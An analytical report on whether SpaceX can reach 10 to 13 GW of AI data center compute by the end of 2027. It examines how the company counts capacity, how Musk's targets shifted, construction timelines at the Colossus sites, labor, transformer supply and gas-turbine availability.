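# Power, cooling and supply constraints on SpaceX's plan to build 10 to 13 GW of AI data centers by the end of 2027

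## What SpaceX says it will build, and how its gigawatts are counted

Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002 as a rocket company. It launches most of the mass that reaches orbit each year and runs Starlink, a satellite internet service. It also became a data center company in February 2026, when it acquired xAI, a company Musk started in 2023 that develops the Grok language models. The acquisition included two data center complexes in and around Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for its stock market listing that June, describes both. Colossus 1, which the company calls Colossus, is in Memphis. Colossus 2 is a group of data centers in Memphis and just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

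SpaceX uses the chips in these buildings to train and run Grok, and rents them to other companies, including Google and Anthropic. Anthropic, whose Claude models compete with Grok, took all of Colossus 1 in May 2026, according to *Colossus 1* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large AI data centers. By the third quarter of 2026, the AI division had become SpaceX's largest business. Total revenue was $14.6 billion, according to Wheatley's *SpaceX's stock soars as Elon Musk reveals crushing earnings and revenue beat* (2026). The AI division brought in $7.6 billion of that, according to East Money's *算力狂飙、星舰高飞！SpaceX财报会* (2026), a Chinese account of the earnings call with a long translation.

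### What a gigawatt of compute is

Data center companies usually state a site's size in electric power, because power limits how many chips it can run. A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A site's gigawatts measure how fast its machines can draw electricity. They are only a rough guide to how much computing the machines do, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

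The prospectus gives enough detail to estimate how many chips a gigawatt can run. The first cluster at Colossus 1 had about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs (the processors that do most of the arithmetic in AI) and about 130 megawatts of what SpaceX calls compute power, or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU. Colossus 2 opened with 110,000 GB200s at 210 megawatts, and SpaceX then added 110,000 of the newer GB300s at 220 megawatts. Each GB300 therefore accounts for 2 kilowatts, so a gigawatt of compute power would run about half a million of them.

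In its quarterly results, SpaceX reports "nameplate compute". The company's listing documents, as quoted in the trade-press article *Musk: SpaceX Is Actively Seeking More AI Compute Customers* (2026), define this as the number of GPUs installed at the end of the period "multiplied by their respective all-in power draw". The measure excludes cooling, power losses and other building load, according to the company's second-quarter report to regulators, as cited in *SpaceX, Adding It Up* by the investment newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026). It is also specific to SpaceX and is not part of the audited accounts. It is therefore a good measure of change from one SpaceX quarter to the next but a poor one for comparing SpaceX with other companies.

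Under this definition a GPU counts once it is installed, even if it lacks the power and cooling to run, so the stated capacity can be much larger than the capacity that can operate. Musk said Colossus 2 had 1 GW when it opened in January 2026, but satellite images from that month reportedly showed cooling equipment for 350 MW. SpaceX's later figures do not support his claim either. At the end of March the company put the combined capacity of both complexes at about 1.0 GW, and the two clusters it listed as online at Colossus 2 total 430 MW.

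Since then, outside estimates have come closer to the company's count. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates the site's IT power, the draw of all its computing equipment, from satellite and drone pictures of the cooling plant and from company disclosures. It puts Colossus 2 at 490 megawatts in early April and 946 in mid-June. Adding Epoch AI's 340 megawatts for Colossus 1 gives 0.83 GW in April, against SpaceX's 1.0 GW, and 1.29 GW in June, against SpaceX's 1.4. The outside estimate was therefore 17% below the company's figure in the spring and 8% below it by summer. A gap of this kind would be explained by GPUs that were in their racks but not yet running, GPUs that arrived in the last two weeks of June, or error in estimating a building's load from its fans. Because Epoch AI relies partly on SpaceX's disclosures, the check is not fully independent. Even so, the unresolved difference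 is one or two hundred megawatts, which is small beside a target of 13 GW.

### The targets, call by call

Musk has given targets for the end of 2027 on two earnings calls, and the number 10 came up in both with different meanings.

On the first call, on 4 August 2026, Musk said he expected SpaceX to finish 2026 with over 2 GW of compute. He said the cumulative total, meaning everything running by the end of 2027, might be "closer to 10 gigawatts of compute than 5 gigawatts of compute", according to the edited transcript (SpaceX, 2026). Read literally, that means more than 7.5 GW. Subtracting the 2 GW expected by the end of 2026 leaves an incremental target, the capacity added during 2027, of at least 5.5 GW, or 8 GW if the total reached 10. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027*, a report for the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), gave Musk's aim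 as 6 to 8 GW incremental. That range does not appear in Musk's remarks in the transcript, but it is close to the result of the subtraction.

Musk gave higher figures on a call on 20 October. Cape Fear Advisors quoted him as "highly confident of 10 gigawatts incremental" in 2027 and "surprised" if SpaceX had less than 13 GW by the end of that year. He also called the chance of more than 20 GW of compute "non-zero" but small. In the East Money translation, Musk said that the 10 GW did not include the 2.5 to 3 GW due by the end of 2026, and that a total below 13 GW was therefore unlikely. The two accounts agree on the gigawatts, but the translation is AI-assisted and not reliable on every number. It gives Musk's estimate of annualized revenue at the end of 2027 as low as $100 billion, while Cape Fear Advisors reports $500 billion.

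So the October figures of 10 and 13 GW describe roughly the same target. The first is the capacity SpaceX would add in 2027, and the second is its total at the end of that year. SpaceX expects to end 2026 with 2.5 to 3 GW, so adding 10 GW would bring the total to between 12.5 and 13 GW. To reach 13 GW, it has to end 2026 at the top of that range or add slightly more than 10 GW in 2027.

The 10 GW figures Musk gave in August and October are different targets. The August figure was roughly the total capacity expected by the end of 2027, while the October figure was the capacity to be added during that year. Between the two calls, Musk raised the expected total by at least 3 GW and the expected addition by at least 2 GW, but the headline number remained 10 GW. SemiAnalysis reported on 3 November that the estimate had risen to about 13 GW, well above the firm's own August forecast of about 10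 GW by the end of 2027. This was not an increase on what Musk had said two weeks earlier, because the 13 GW is the total and his 10 GW was only the addition.

Press coverage has blurred these distinctions. Axios' *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO* (2026) gave the August target as "up to 10 gigawatts", which presents a loose estimate as a maximum. The Decoder's *SpaceX’s ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* opened by saying that capacity would grow more than fivefold by the end of 2027, "finishing the year above two gigawatts". However, 2 GW was the target for 2026, and five times the 1.4 GW that SpaceX then had is 7 GW. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026) correctly reported the October figure as an addition, but a reader who remembered the August target could easily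 mistake one for the other.

SpaceX's separate plan for up to 20 GW of power and cooling equipment has also caused confusion. The equipment's capacity is deliberately larger than the compute it will serve. S&P Global (2026) labelled the figure correctly, but Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) put it straight after the forecast of 2 GW of compute and said Musk "went further", as though both figures measured the same thing.

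The 2027 figures are also less certain than the quarterly record. Musk gave them orally, with differing confidence in each, and both calls opened with the standard legal caution about forward-looking statements. In August the chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, gave a compute figure for the end of 2026 but not for 2027.

### The record, and the pace that 10 GW requires

The table tracks SpaceX's nameplate compute from the middle of 2025, when it was 0.4 GW. The last three rows are forecasts by SpaceX executives. The monthly rates are the capacity added divided by the number of months.

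| Date | Nameplate compute (GW) | Added since the row used for comparison (GW) | Average per month (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2025 | 0.4 | | |
| 30 September 2025 | 0.6 | 0.2 in three months | 0.07 |
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 | 0.4 in six months | 0.07 |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 | 0.4 in three months | 0.13 |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 | 0.3 in three months | 0.10 |
| 31 October 2026 (spoken) | nearly 2, or nearly 2.2 | 0.3 to 0.5 in one month | 0.3 to 0.5 |
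| 31 December 2026 (expected) | 2.5 to 3 | 0.8 to 1.3 since 30 September | 0.27 to 0.43 |
| 31 December 2027 (target) | 13 | 10 in twelve months | 0.83 |

SpaceX rounds its figures to the nearest tenth of a gigawatt, so a reported gain of 0.3 GW could be anything from about 0.2 to 0.4 GW. Allowing for that, the company built a fairly steady 0.1 GW a month through the spring and summer of 2026, and the filed figures up to September show no sharp increase in that rate.

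The acceleration should appear in October, but the evidence for that month is poor. Cape Fear Advisors compared three published transcripts of the call. In two of them Johnsen expects nearly 2.2 GW by the end of the month, and in the third nearly 2 GW. The newsletter tried to determine which figure was right from the number of chips being installed. Musk had said that SpaceX was bringing roughly 200,000 GB300s online each month, and two of the transcripts give 220,000 in a later answer. At 1.4 to 2.0 kilowatts per processor, those counts imply 0.28 to 0.44 GW a month, which the newsletter thought fit the lower figure better.

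Cluster figures in SpaceX's prospectus allow a narrower estimate. They work out to between 1.8 and 2.0 kilowatts per GB300, which makes the monthly increase 0.36 to 0.44 GW and the end-October total 2.06 to 2.14 GW. That total is about halfway between the two readings, and the starting figure of 1.7 GW is rounded, so this estimate can't establish which reading is right. The replay that SpaceX posted on X could. If SpaceX did what Johnsen expected, then on either reading it added at least three times as much capacity in October as in an average month of the third quarter.

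Adding 10 GW in a year means adding 0.83 GW a month, about eight times the third-quarter rate and roughly twice what SpaceX seems to have been aiming for in October. Capacity at the end of 2026 is uncertain, but the last filed figure was 1.7 GW at the end of September. From there, SpaceX would have to add 11.3 GW in fifteen months to reach 13 GW by the end of 2027, compared with the 1.3 GW it added in the previous fifteen months.

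The additions will probably be uneven, since data halls open in large blocks. A slow start would leave more capacity to add late in the year. If SpaceX began January 2027 at 0.4 GW a month and increased the rate steadily, reaching 10 GW for the year would require adding almost 1.3 GW in December alone, close to the 1.4 GW of its entire fleet in June 2026.

Musk's chip numbers are too low to reach the target unless something else changes. In the East Money translation, he said SpaceX would keep up a pace of about 200,000 processors a month in 2027 while moving mainly to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to the GB300. At 2 kilowatts each, those processors would add 0.4 GW a month, or 4.8 GW over the year, which is less than half the target. To add 10 GW, either each processor would have to draw a little over 4 kilowatts, twice as much as a GB300, or SpaceX would have to install far more of them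 each month. Musk may have meant the 200,000 as a starting rate, and the translation may have oversimplified what he said. Taken as it stands, that rate would leave SpaceX with 7 or 8 GW at the end of 2027, close to where the August target began.

The first test of SpaceX's plan comes at the end of December 2026. In August the company told investors to expect over 2 GW by then, and in October it raised that to between 2.5 and 3 GW. Epoch AI's projection, last updated in August, is that Colossus 2 will not reach 1.53 GW of IT power until February 2027, when its third building should be complete. Adding Colossus 1 brings the total to about 1.9 GW. Either SpaceX is building much faster than satellite images suggested in the summer, or a substantial part of the year-end capacity has to come from outside these two complexes.

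### From nameplate compute to facility power

A data center needs more electricity than its chips draw. It also has to run cooling pumps and fans, lights and offices, and its transformers and power supplies lose some power as heat. Facility power is the sum of all this and the computing load. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is total facility power divided by the power of the IT equipment, and SpaceX's prospectus uses this standard definition. A PUE of 1.2 means that a site needs 20% on top of its computing load.

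The conversion is a multiplication. The middle columns of the table below treat nameplate compute as the whole computing load, and the last column applies a correction.

| PUE | Facility power for the 10 GW added in 2027 | Facility power for 13 GW in total | The same 13 GW if nameplate covers GPU servers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.0 GW | 14.3 GW | 16.3 GW |
| 1.2 | 12.0 GW | 15.6 GW | 17.8 GW |
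| 1.3 | 13.0 GW | 16.9 GW | 19.3 GW |

Each 0.1 difference in PUE amounts to 1.3 GW across the full 13 GW, nearly as much as all the compute SpaceX had in June 2026.

The correction is needed because the meaning of "all-in power draw" is not quite clear. Epoch AI takes "compute power" in SpaceX's prospectus to mean the draw of the GPU servers alone. Its estimates of total IT power at Colossus 2 are consistently about 14% higher than SpaceX's figures (239 MW versus 210 MW, and 490 MW versus 430 MW). If nameplate compute also counts only the GPU servers, 13 GW of it corresponds to 14.8 GW of IT load, plus overhead for cooling and losses.

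The narrow reading is open to some doubt. Epoch AI's totals for the two complexes are below SpaceX's nameplate figures even with the extra 14% included, so SpaceX may already count more than servers when it says "all-in". The gap could also exist because SpaceX counted GPUs that were not yet running. The plain conversion, 15.6 GW at a PUE of 1.2, is the more reasonable central estimate, but anyone sizing the power supply would have to take the possibility of 17.8 GW seriously.

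These are peak figures. Nameplate compute is calculated with every GPU at full draw, but a working fleet will use less on average because some chips are always idle or under repair. The power supply still has to cover the hours when nearly all of them are busy. Running 13 GW of nameplate compute at full load would take between 14 and 19 GW of electricity, and most of the SpaceX buildings that would use it were not yet running in the autumn of 2026.

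## Finding sites and putting up buildings

In autumn 2026, nearly all of SpaceX's running chips were in Colossus 1 and a few buildings at Colossus 2. To add 10 GW in 2027, the company has to find room for several times as many chips and finish the buildings early enough to fill them before the year ends.

### What a site needs

Empty land is easy to find. Strebig reported in *SpaceXAI and Southaven agree to $40M land swap* (2026) that SpaceX acquired 51 acres for one new data center in Southaven. Twenty such plots would cover about 1,000 acres, or 1.6 square miles. It is harder to find land that also has a large gas pipeline nearby, a possible grid connection, water, enough construction workers and officials who will approve the project quickly. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected in August that SpaceX would have to search the whole country for such places, though they thought there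 were more than enough.

The Southaven plot has several of these advantages. It is across the road from the Southaven plant, the gas-turbine station that supplies Colossus 2. The city had used the plot for police and fire training, and gave it up for 69 acres elsewhere and $40 million toward new city buildings. Southaven's industrial zoning treats "data storage" as a kind of warehouse, so the city had no data center rules to apply. Its aldermen approved the design on 1 September. Charlie Hoots, the only one to vote no, told Strebig that too much was going on and nothing was finished. Two weeks before the vote, the neighboring city of Olive Branch had passed strict limits on data centers.

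Other places may be less welcoming. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) cites a March Gallup poll in which 71% of US adults opposed AI data centers in their area. Harress (2026) reports in *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* that voters in several parts of the country rejected data center projects on 3 November.

SpaceX wants up to 6 GW at its largest proposed site, a campus in Cochise County, Arizona, that Musk has named Colossus 3. The site depends on a local vote. According to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026), the vote is set for 9 December, but the state's attorney general has asked the county to delay it. SpaceX cites $3.6 billion of grid upgrades. The site could contribute in 2027 only if the county approves it soon and gas turbines supply the power until the grid is ready.

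Mississippi's environmental regulators allege that SpaceX began building in Southaven without the water permits it needed, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). SpaceX told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million. It planned to spend $659 million on one building nearby, according to Baxtel's data center directory entry *xAI*, so fines of less than 1% of that amount give it little reason to delay construction while it waits for permits.

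### From bare ground to running chips

Crews first build the shell by clearing and leveling the ground, pouring foundations, and putting up the frame, roof and walls. Other crews install the electrical plant, which includes transformers to lower the voltage and switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power and cut off faults. The cooling plant consists of chillers, pumps, fans and extensive piping. A hall is energized once it has working power and cooling. Technicians then bring in the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the GPUs, and connect them to power, coolant and the network. Finally, during commissioning, engineers run the equipment under load, look for faulty parts and check what happens when something fails.

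These stages can overlap, and at Colossus 2 they overlapped a lot. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) reports that a picture Musk posted showed racks in the first building in July 2025. On 8 September the gas turbines across the state line were still not fully connected, and Epoch AI judged from satellite images that they were ready only by 19 October. SpaceX has since gone further and often starts a building before settling on a power source, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026). This saves time if the power arrives, but otherwise leaves the company with a finished building it cannot use.

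Satellite images are good evidence for the early stages. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* marks buildings, substations, on-site power, backup power and cooling equipment on pictures of each site. Analysts can also estimate a site's capacity from its cooling units, because each type can remove a roughly known amount of heat. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September 2025 and concluded that they could support 200 MW.

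The later stages happen indoors, so an image from above can't establish whether the racks have arrived, whether a hall has power or how far the testing has got. ServerNews' *SpaceX намерена запустить в 2027 году 10 ГВт мощностей ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian summary of a Tom's Hardware article, noted that buildings had gone up at SpaceX's newest sites where there was bare ground a few months before, but that they did not necessarily contain any GPUs.

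Images also go out of date quickly at this pace. Epoch AI used pictures taken no later than June to forecast that the third building at Colossus 2 would be operational in February 2027. It later counted the building as operational by 28 October 2026, four months earlier than forecast.

SpaceX seems to have cut short commissioning, the easiest stage to shorten. Its sites in Tennessee and Mississippi ran for months without backup power or cooling after a rushed build, according to Shopifreaks' *SpaceX replaces AI data center leaders with rocket executives after reliability problems* (2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. SpaceX then put managers from its rocket and satellite businesses in charge. They are installing more backup equipment and testing it more thoroughly before opening a site, according to another summary on the stock-news page Live Terminal.

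The Information's original article was headlined *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion*, but Musk increased the 2027 target about seven weeks later. Either SpaceX expects the extra testing to add little time, or the target does not allow for it.

### Old buildings and new ones

SpaceX has built data centers both by retrofitting existing buildings and by constructing new ones. Installing electrical and cooling equipment in an existing factory or warehouse saves the time needed for foundations, frame and roof, but the size and layout are already set. New construction takes more work but lets the company design for dense computing and reuse the design elsewhere. Colossus 1 and the first part of Colossus 2 were retrofits. MiniHard, a four-story building at Colossus 2, was SpaceX's first data center built on open ground.

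The build times usually quoted for these projects are not directly comparable, because they start and stop at different points.

| Project | Route | Quoted time | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Retrofit | 122 days | Beginning of work | First 100,000 GPUs online |
| Colossus 2, first 200 MW | Retrofit | Six months | Purchase of the warehouse, 7 March 2025 | 119 chillers on site, 22 August 2025 |
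| MiniHard | New | About five months | Frame begins to rise, March 2026 | End of construction |
| Gun Range | New | About four months (projected) | Not stated | End of construction |

xAI said at the time that the first 100,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 took 122 days and that doubling the number took another 92. Those first 100,000 drew about 130 MW, less than half of the 300 MW that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues say took 122 days.

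The six months for Colossus 2 cover the time until the cooling equipment was on site, not until chips were in use. SemiAnalysis itself warned that GPUs start running some time after a data center is ready. Epoch AI puts the start of the first cluster at about 19 October 2025, seven and a half months after the purchase. This was still fast, since Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI had needed 15 months to build as much.

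The five-month figure for MiniHard starts when the frame began to rise, so it excludes earlier work on the ground. Its end point is also uncertain. Hardiman (2026), in *SpaceXAI has built another Memphis data center*, reported on 30 July that Musk appeared to acknowledge the building was up, but Strebig still listed it as under construction five weeks later. MiniHard is probably the building Epoch AI counts as the third, which had half a roof in mid-June and was operational by 28 October. If so, MiniHard took up to seven or eight months to go from first steel to running chips.

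Gun Range is SpaceX's name for a plot just south of the state line, almost certainly the former police training ground in Southaven. Knuhtsen and colleagues expected construction there to take about four months. They also wrote that, as of 14 September, no data hall had started going up at the new sites they were tracking at Colossus 2 and in Texas. If Gun Range was one of those sites, four months counted the same way as MiniHard's would end in mid-January 2027. Musk's date was the end of November, eleven weeks after 14 September.

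Retrofits can run late too. Bloomberg's *Musk's xAI Buys Building to Expand 'Colossus' Data Center* (2025) reported that xAI had bought a third building, in Southaven, by the end of December 2025. The company named the 810,000-square-foot warehouse MACROHARDRR. It was due to start operating in February 2026, according to Converge Digest's *xAI commits $20B to 2 GW AI data center in Mississippi*. In September, Strebig still listed it as under construction, although some of its halls were probably running by then.

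MiniHard and the first phase of Colossus 2 both took between seven and eight months to get chips running, but MiniHard is 450 to 500 MW, compared with 210 MW for the Colossus 2 phase. SpaceX has recently added capacity faster mainly by putting up bigger buildings, rather than by finishing each one sooner. This matters for 2027 because a company can repeat a new design wherever it finds suitable land, while large empty warehouses close to gas supplies are harder to find.

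### The sites in view

The table lists the Colossus 2 buildings and the other sites known or suspected in early December 2026. It leaves out Colossus 1, which was already complete.

| Site | Capacity | Stage and date | According to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macrohard, Memphis (first building of Colossus 2) | Part of the complex's 946 MW of IT power in June 2026 | Running | Epoch AI |
| MACROHARDRR, Southaven | No separate figure | Under construction in September 2026, probably running in part | Strebig; ServerNews |
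| MiniHard, Memphis | 450 to 500 MW | Probably running by 28 October 2026 | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues; Epoch AI |
| Gun Range, Southaven | No figure; 660,000 square feet | Under construction in November 2026, due at the end of that month | Strebig; Harress |
| Project SPAM, Southaven | No figure | Under construction in November 2026, due in December | Baxtel; Harress |
| Starbase, Texas | Part of more than 2 GW at new sites here and at Colossus 2 | Apparently under construction in late October 2026 | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
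| Terafab, Grimes County, Texas | No figure | Suspected; SpaceX has talked to county officials | Knuhtsen and colleagues |
| Colossus 3, Cochise County, Arizona | Up to 6 GW requested | Proposed; county vote set for 9 December 2026 | Voltgrid News |

Project SPAM is named after Hormel Foods' canned meat. Baxtel describes it as a retrofit of a former Hormel distribution warehouse, but Harress writes that it will replace a SPAM factory. Before Musk mentioned the project publicly, Harress asked the company, eight Southaven officials and the state regulator about it and received no answers. There may be other undisclosed sites.

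SpaceX is converting part of Starbase, the south Texas campus where it builds and launches its Starship rocket, to data centers. It already controls the land there. Knuhtsen and colleagues infer from a recorded meeting with county officials that there will also be a data center at Terafab, Musk's planned chip factory. SpaceX had also looked at several other places in Texas by July, according to Reuters' *SpaceX plans Texas data center expansion, The Information reports* (2026).

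Gun Range and SPAM are the next tests of the schedule. As of 5 December, there was no clear public evidence that Gun Range had opened on time, and SPAM's deadline had not yet passed. In a 29 November post, Musk described work on a larger grid connection for Colossus 2 as still under way, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026), but this doesn't show that Gun Range is late, since it could start on other power. An announcement that Gun Range had opened wouldn't be sufficient evidence either, because Musk's January figure for Colossus 2 was far higher than the cooling equipment there could support.

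If the third building at Colossus 2 added as much as Epoch AI projected, the two complexes reached about 1.9 GW of IT power in late October rather than in February. That is close to the lower of the two October figures attributed to SpaceX's chief financial officer, and it suggests that the company was building faster than it appeared to be in the summer's satellite images. To meet its year-end forecast of 2.5 to 3 GW, SpaceX has to add the remaining 0.6 to 1.1 GW at Gun Range, SPAM, Starbase and in any unfinished halls in the older buildings within about two months.

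### Twenty buildings in a year

If a new building holds 500 MW, as MiniHard does at the top of its range, 10 GW requires 20 of them. SpaceX would have to complete one every 18 days if the work were spread evenly over 2027. If each takes five months to build, SpaceX would have eight or nine under construction all year (20 × 5/12 ≈ 8.3).

In a less favorable case, where a building takes seven and a half months to reach running chips, 12 or 13 have to be in progress at once. At 450 MW each, the total rises from 20 buildings to 22. An uneven pace over the year would also raise the peak number in progress. If SpaceX began at 0.4 GW a month and sped up steadily, it would need to complete about 5.5 GW between August and December. It would then need 11 buildings in progress at the start of August, even if each took five months.

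For a building to count toward the target, SpaceX has to start it by the end of July 2027 if it takes five months to build, and by the middle of May if it takes seven and a half. At an even pace, SpaceX would have started the buildings due in January 2027 by the end of August 2026. In early November, the publicly known construction sites were Gun Range, SPAM, Starbase and possibly what remained of MACROHARDRR. SpaceX would have to run about two or three times as many projects at once as it seems to have run that autumn, though this comparison is rough because Starbase may contain several buildings.

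The cost of the buildings is unlikely to stop SpaceX's plan. The $659 million planned for MiniHard is less than 3% of the cost of a data center that size filled with chips, at the $50 billion per gigawatt that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume. SpaceX can therefore afford to start buildings before it is sure of filling them.

Skilled labor is a more serious limit. Electricians are probably the hardest workers to find, because every hall needs them for months and other companies are building data centers at the same time. There is little direct evidence of a shortage at SpaceX's sites, but in early October the company offered employees 20% extra pay for six-week assignments in Memphis and Southaven, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026), which cites an internal email seen by Business Insider. Temporary transfers can help speed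 up work at one complex, but they seem unlikely to be enough to staff eight or nine projects for a year.

Construction workers also need housing. Musk has been trying to buy hundreds of homes near Colossus 2, partly to house construction crews and partly to quiet complaints about noise, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Memphis is a large city with many tradespeople within commuting distance. Starbase and Cochise County are far more remote, so SpaceX would probably have to bring in and house a larger share of the workforce there.

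Transformers and switchgear could delay a data center even after the building's shell is complete. All of the roughly 12 GW of facility power for the new compute has to pass through them. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order, and US buyers have recently often waited more than a year for them. With waits that long, SpaceX would have needed to order most of the equipment it needs for 2027 by the end of 2026. Its plan for up to 20 GW of power and cooling equipment suggests that it has been ordering ahead, but no public breakdown shows how much of that is transformers or switchgear, or when it will arrive.

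Prefabricated modules could ease the labor shortage. A factory assembles the switchgear, pumps and wiring into large units, which crews on site only have to set down and connect. Much of the electrical work then takes place indoors while crews lay the foundations. Tesla may already be making such units for SpaceX, according to ServerNews, though this is speculation. Modules would do less to ease the equipment shortage, since they need the same transformers and breakers that electricians would otherwise install on site.

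Management may be as scarce as labor. SpaceX has run much of the Southaven work through its own affiliates and engineers, using specialist firms but no single general contractor, according to CNR's *1.2-Gig Musk Data Center Rises in Southhaven, Mississippi*. This avoids a layer of negotiation, but the company's own staff must coordinate every crew and delivery. Musk said in October that he was spending up to four days a week in Memphis to get Colossus 2 running, according to Cardozo's *Elon Musk dijo que pasa hasta cuatro días a la semana* (2026). He can't spend that much time at each of Memphis, Starbase and Arizona, so the 2027 buildings will depend more on managers who have not yet built this fast at several sites at once.

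## Getting enough gas turbines

SpaceX wants to add 10 GW of compute in 2027, which needs about 12 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected the company to rely heavily on on-site generation, burning natural gas beside the data centers and supplying them directly.

### Why SpaceX doesn't wait for the grid

Before connecting a load the size of a small city, a utility studies how the load would affect the rest of the network. The utility then usually has to build a substation and sometimes new lines. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical case in which a utility promises a developer 500 MW in 2027, then says it can't deliver until 2029 because it can't get the transformers and high-voltage breakers sooner. Utilities often pay no penalty for such delays. Customers may have to pay for 85% of the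 power they request whether they use it or not, according to the property firm JLL, quoted by Latitude Media.

The US is also short of power plants. Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues expect the grid to gain less than 10 GW of gas-fired capacity in each of 2026 and 2027, so SpaceX's extra demand in 2027 would exceed all the gas-fired capacity added nationwide that year. A gas plant now takes at least four years to build, up from about two.

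Colossus 2 shows the difference in speed. SpaceX's AI business bought the first warehouse there in March 2025, and less than six months later Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted enough chillers on the site to cool about 200 MW. The site didn't start drawing power from a grid connection of nearly 1 GW until around the start of December 2026, according to Focal News' *Musk's Colossus 2 AI Data Center Now Drawing Power From TVA Grid* (2026). That is almost 21 months after the purchase, which is fast for a connection of that size.

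On-site power usually costs more than grid power, but the difference is small compared with what a data center costs and can earn. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the cost of a plant for 1 GW of computing load at about $5 billion. That is a tenth of the $50 billion cost of a finished 1 GW data center, and SemiAnalysis thinks SpaceX can rent out a gigawatt for $30 to $50 billion a year if it delivers early.

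On-site power generation is proven, but not at this scale. Holbrook and colleagues expect on-site plants to power about 3 GW of computing load across the United States by the end of 2026. SpaceX would have to add more than three times that in a year.

### The machines on offer

A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin blades that turn a generator. A simple-cycle plant then releases the exhaust, while a combined-cycle plant uses it to make steam for a second turbine. The combined-cycle plant produces much more electricity from the same fuel but takes far longer to build.

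Engineers measure efficiency by heat rate, the number of British thermal units (Btu) of fuel burned to generate one kilowatt-hour of electricity. A kilowatt-hour equals 3,412 Btu, so a turbine with a heat rate of 9,500 turns about 36% of its fuel's energy into electricity.

Most of the table comes from *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025). The delivery times are from December 2025, and turbines now take longer.

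| Machine | Size of one unit | Efficiency | Delivery of a new unit | Installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small turbines | 5 to 60 MW | About 36% | 12 to 36 months | Usually 2 to 4 weeks |
| Large-frame turbines | Roughly 400 MW | Over 60% in combined cycle | 2028 or later | About two years in combined cycle |
| Reciprocating engines | 0.5 to 20 MW | About 40% | 15 to 24 months | Weeks for small units, up to 10 months for large ones |
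| Fuel cells | 0.3 MW | 49 to 57% | Limited by one main maker | Weeks |

Small turbines suit a company that needs power quickly. Some are jet engines adapted to drive a generator, and others are industrial machines designed for use on the ground. The smallest fit on trucks, so a rental company can move one from a finished job to a new site and have it running within weeks. SpaceX's AI business used 16 MW truck-mounted units in Memphis.

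Large-frame turbines, the type utilities buy, burn less fuel per unit of electricity but are much harder to move and install, partly because the core of one can weigh 300 to 500 tons. They also make a plant harder to back up, because a single failure removes 400 MW.

Reciprocating engines use pistons, like car engines. They handle heat and dust better than turbines, and utilities rarely compete for them, so data center developers have been switching to them. But to produce 12 GW, SpaceX would need about 2,800 engines of the 4.25 MW size used at OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, not counting spares. If each needed a minor service every 2,000 hours, crews would have to carry out more than 12,000 services a year.

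Fuel cells make electricity from gas without burning it, so they cause little local air pollution and are easier to permit. They cost $3,000 to $4,000 per kilowatt, around twice as much as turbines or engines. Bloom Energy, which has nearly all the orders for fuel cells, aimed to be able to make 2 GW a year by the end of 2026. At that rate, it would need six years to make 12 GW, even if it sold everything to SpaceX.

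For 2027, the delivery times matter more than the other columns. A small turbine ordered in December 2026 on an 18-month wait would arrive in June 2028. By September 2026, the first open factory slots for turbines were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. SpaceX therefore has to meet most of its 2027 needs with turbines it has already ordered, turbines it rents or buys second-hand, and delivery slots that other buyers give up. Those slots are expensive. In one public case, the buyer paid 16% above the original price, or 46% once all costs were included. With rents as high as SpaceX's, the premium is probably worth paying.

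### How SpaceX built its fleet

The first large supplier was Solaris Energy Infrastructure, a listed company that rents out gas turbines. By September 2025, xAI had contracted for 1,140 MW, two-thirds of everything Solaris had on order, according to Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues. About 240 MW was at Colossus 1. A joint venture, 50.1% owned by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI, would own the other 900 MW. Renting from Solaris let xAI avoid the factory queue for only part of the fleet. Solaris expected to have the full 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, well over a year after xAI signed the contracts.

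SpaceX's AI business has also ordered 1.9 GW of large-frame turbines from Doosan Enerbility, a South Korean manufacturer, according to Pandey and colleagues. They estimate that machines of this class take 24 to 30 months to build, install and test. Counting from December 2025, when they reported the order, the turbines would be ready between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028. SpaceX might get power sooner by running them in simple cycle at first, but it would be risky to count on much of this order for the 2027 target.

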